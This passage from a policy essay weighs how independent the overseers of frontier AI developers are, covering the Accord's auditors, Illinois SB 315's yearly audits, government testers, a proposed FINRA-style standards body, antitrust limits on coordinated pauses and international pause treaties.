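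Banks have long used a similar system, the "three lines of defence": the traders' own managers, then a risk department, then internal auditors. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", because risk staff and auditors lacked the status to challenge those who made the money. AI companies could have the same problem. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them.

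The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

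The order of these deadlines is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will check. The company will also write those standards itself. Even under Gujarat's old rules, when factories chose and paid their own auditors, the state set the legal limits on pollution. Anthropic already pays Accenture to evaluate it, so it could probably meet the December deadline without changing anything.

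An auditor under the Accord also has a different job from an overseer of pauses. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working, but the Accord sets no level of capability at which work has to stop. A company with excellent monitoring could therefore pass its audit while training a model that nobody should train.

The smallest useful change would be to choose each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms and give it a three-year contract that the company could not end early. This needs no new law. A board committee could hire the auditor instead, as American law has required of listed companies since 2002. But a committee at Meta might not be much more independent than the managers, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

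The White House should not choose the auditors either. The task force that agreed the deadlines answers to the president, and its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton ran the SEC in 2017, when it replaced the entire board of the PCAOB, the audit regulator. He had a reason, because the board had just been through a scandal over staff who leaked inspection plans to an audit firm. But auditors chosen by the task force would know that it could replace them too.

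### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois went further than the Accord by making audits compulsory. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the laws in California and New York do not require this.

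Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is true of compliance, but the developer still decides much of what it has to comply with. The developer must publish a framework that sets the thresholds at which its models' capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and describes what it will do about them. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law, including the duty to follow its own framework.

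If a developer's framework includes a promise to pause, breaking that promise is an offence in Illinois, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the developer can remove the promise, as Anthropic did with its own in February 2026, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The penalties are also tiny, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

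The audit rules are better on expertise than on independence. Auditors must have technical knowledge of frontier model safety, and Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, summarises the law as barring any auditor with a financial interest in the developer. That would exclude a shareholder, but it might not exclude a consulting firm that helps its clients adopt the developer's models, or an auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year. The audit fee also gives the auditor a reason to please the developer.

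Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy with a summary and sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Illinois law exempts any unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so officials could see what the developer removed but the public could not. From January 2029, the agency will publish a yearly report that describes incidents only in anonymised and aggregated form.

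Many important models may fall outside the law. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The audits may also meet resistance before they start, since the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. To avoid duplication, the law lets a developer comply by following a federal law, or even federal guidance, if the state agency finds the federal audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own. The Accord in its present form is very unlikely to qualify.

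Illinois could greatly improve the auditors' independence with a short amendment. The law already requires the agency to charge large developers their share of the cost of administering the Act. If that cost included the audits, the agency could assign the auditors and pay them from the fees, much as the researchers did in the Gujarat experiment. Developers would spend about the same amount as before. The agency would still need to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

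### Government testers

Under government testing, the developer doesn't pay the tester, but the tester works for politicians. The US government's testing body, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the executive order on reviewing frontier models that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the administration's goal as ensuring that the best and safest technology "is deployed rapidly".

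The United States has combined promotion and safety in one agency before. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear power, and after 1954 it also licensed private reactors. Critics complained that it was too lenient with the industry it was trying to build. Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that, under the voluntary framework that followed the June order, companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. METR spent more than twice that long inside Anthropic to answer one question about the speed of research. Testing then is also too late for a pause in training, because the model is already finished.

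Goryachev also describes a classified threshold. The details of a test on biological weapons could help someone build one, so keeping them secret makes sense. But if the threshold is secret too, outsiders can't tell whether officials applied it or acted because they disliked the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework.

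In mid-2026 the administration held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI with little explanation, so the worry about arbitrary decisions is justified. The episode also shows that the US government can stop a release in practice, even though its testing is officially voluntary. The most helpful change would be to separate the finding from the decision. CAISI's technical staff could publish a dated finding on each model, measured against a published threshold, before any official decided what to do about it, so that an administration that overruled its own testers would have to do so openly.

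Britain's AI Security Institute is more removed from such decisions because it doesn't make them. In its 2024 approach to evaluations, the institute wrote that it was not a regulator, that companies remained responsible for release decisions, and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. An overseer of pauses has to be willing to give verdicts of that kind on safety.

The institute also depends on companies' goodwill for access. *Time* reported in August 2025 that Google had given it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, which could have made access compulsory. But Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

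A legal right of access would increase the institute's power the most. Letting its director publish findings without ministers' approval would be simpler and would do more for its independence. Britain made a similar change in 2008, when it put official statistics under an authority that answers to Parliament instead of ministers.

### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis's proposal is meant to avoid dependence on government money while giving the overseer more authority than a voluntary pool would have. On 14 July 2026 he called for a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once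 the process had been shown to work, companies would have to go through it to release a model in the United States. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. In September the administration chose the Accord, which is much less demanding for the companies.

The proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join. Members fund FINRA through fees on their revenue, trades and registered staff. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. It keeps the fines, although its own policy limits how it may spend them.

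Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Brokerage firms elect several of the industry members, and the board appoints the public ones. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

This system has several strengths. FINRA has a steady income of more than $1 billion a year without asking Congress for any of it, and it can hire people who know the business. The president does not appoint its board. Because membership is compulsory, a firm that dislikes an inspection can't leave and keep selling shares to the public.

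FINRA has also missed very large frauds. After Allen Stanford's $7 billion Ponzi scheme collapsed in 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that between 2003 and 2005 the organisation had received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates Stanford sold might be fraudulent. Staff had been unsure whether FINRA had jurisdiction, because the certificates came from an offshore bank. But a government agency wouldn't necessarily have done better. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud over 16 years and failed to uncover it.

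Brokerage is a poor guide to how the model would work for AI in one important respect, which is how much the overseer depends on any single member for income. FINRA has thousands of members and can expel almost any of them without losing much income. An AI body would have perhaps five large payers, and one of them might supply a third of its budget.

Nguyen and colleagues list five questions that the proposals leave unresolved. They worry that industry funding could weaken the overseer's independence, because it resembles the system in which bond issuers paid for their own credit ratings. They also worry about "composition drift", in which the public board members' interests change until the board no longer puts the public first. FINRA's method of appointment makes this more likely, because a board that has drifted will choose the next public members.

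Two of their other questions concern what the body would know. It might see only the models that companies chose to show it, and it would struggle to hire testers because the companies employ most of them. It would also hold secrets from every frontier developer, which would make it a prime target for spies. If officials responded by classifying too much, the body could turn into an arm of the intelligence agencies, a problem that FINRA's inspections have never raised.

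The remaining questions are legitimacy and measurement. Allied governments may not accept an American body that the industry pays for, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs and privacy. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a single day. This makes sense for routine supervision, but a pause trigger requires a verdict on a particular model at a particular time. The body would have to give such verdicts despite the unsettled science and state how uncertain they were.

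Their best suggestion is to divide the work. Industry could help pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. A single agreement would cover multi-year funding and access to models, including internal ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Finding neutral institutions would be harder than they suggest. They name the research organisation RAND as a possible evaluator, but RAND's AI work has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and critics already attack that funder's ties to AI evaluators.

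American courts might also limit what a private body could do. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought a private organisation probably can't put a company out of business without a government check first. A private AI body that blocked a release might likewise have to wait for a government agency to agree. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss that agency's leaders at will.

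The legislators who create the body could improve it most by changing who picks the public members. An outside institution with no stake in AI, such as a national academy of sciences, could choose them for long single terms, without input from the companies or the sitting board. This would cost almost nothing and would make composition drift much less likely.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to pause

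A body that competitors jointly fund and obey also has to deal with competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and American courts almost automatically treat a deal between rivals to limit output as illegal. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain capability could look like such a deal.

Competitors can break antitrust law even when they mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous structures, but the Court replied that the law doesn't allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is unsafe. In another case, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled in 1969 without admitting guilt. Companies that coordinate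 the pace of a technology may be trying to protect the public or to avoid having to improve.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat the companies' public support for slowing down as evidence of an unlawful agreement. They may find such an agreement hard to prove. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour, and the law protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to fight, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety staff from talking to their counterparts at other companies.

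Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The experts' answer seems right for some kinds of cooperation. Rivals that share the cost of an overseer are not limiting what they produce, and courts would probably weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. The same applies to common tests, provided the overseer keeps each company's secrets confidential. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state in a letter whether it intends to challenge the plan. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

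Guidance offers much less protection for a joint promise to stop work. An antitrust waiver could cover such a promise. There is a precedent from 2020, when the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the pandemic, with officials supervising their meetings. But companies could use a similar waiver to divide up the market or slow down a smaller rival. It would be safer for the law to order the pause, because developers that obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another and so don't need an exemption.

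An industry-run body would not be immune from antitrust law just because a state created it. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, tried to stop other people from whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity because the state did not actively supervise it. A standards body controlled by developers would need active state supervision to be immune, and that would give government officials more influence over it.

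The Accord could raise the same issue, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, is one of the task force's vice chairs, so the federal government seems unlikely to bring a case over those meetings. Customers and smaller competitors could still sue.

### International proposals

A pause that covered only American companies would leave out their Chinese rivals. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to pause AI development, which would address this gap. The proposal builds on *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 essay by three OpenAI leaders, which called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

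OpenAI's position looks inconsistent because it does not want American regulators to decide whether a company may release a model. It could answer that a national regulator would hold back only its own country's companies, while an international one would treat everyone alike. That argument is fair, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, since an international body would take years to negotiate and a national regulator could start much sooner.

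The governments that host the developers would be the greatest threat to the overseer's independence. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. It threatened to withhold its contribution, which made up 22% of the organisation's budget. The member states dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful, but the organisation already had a new head.

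The World Trade Organization shows how far a voting rule can protect a finding. Under the earlier system, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This worked well until the United States began blocking the appointment of new appeal judges. Since December 2019, the appeals body has had too few members to hear new cases, so a country that loses can stall a ruling by appealing it.

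A treaty on AI pauses should copy the voting rule, so that a finding by the technical experts starts a pause unless a large majority of governments votes against it. It should also close the gap by keeping the experts in office until their successors arrive. The United States and China might refuse to sign such a treaty. But if either could veto a finding against its own companies, the other would have little reason to slow down.

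The Manchester Compact is much less ambitious. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced it on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, where Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek commitments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 is a good place to start because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus and can't enforce what it agrees. Even general statements can fail to win support. In February 2025, the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

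At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. They appointed no outside judge, so when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training less than two years later, no one had the authority to say whether that broke the promise.

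Britain could avoid repeating this by adding a sentence to the Compact that defines a check as independent only if the developer neither chooses nor pays the people who carry it out. Countries could meet that standard through a public agency, a levy or a court-appointed expert. The auditors American companies are hiring under the Accord would not meet it.
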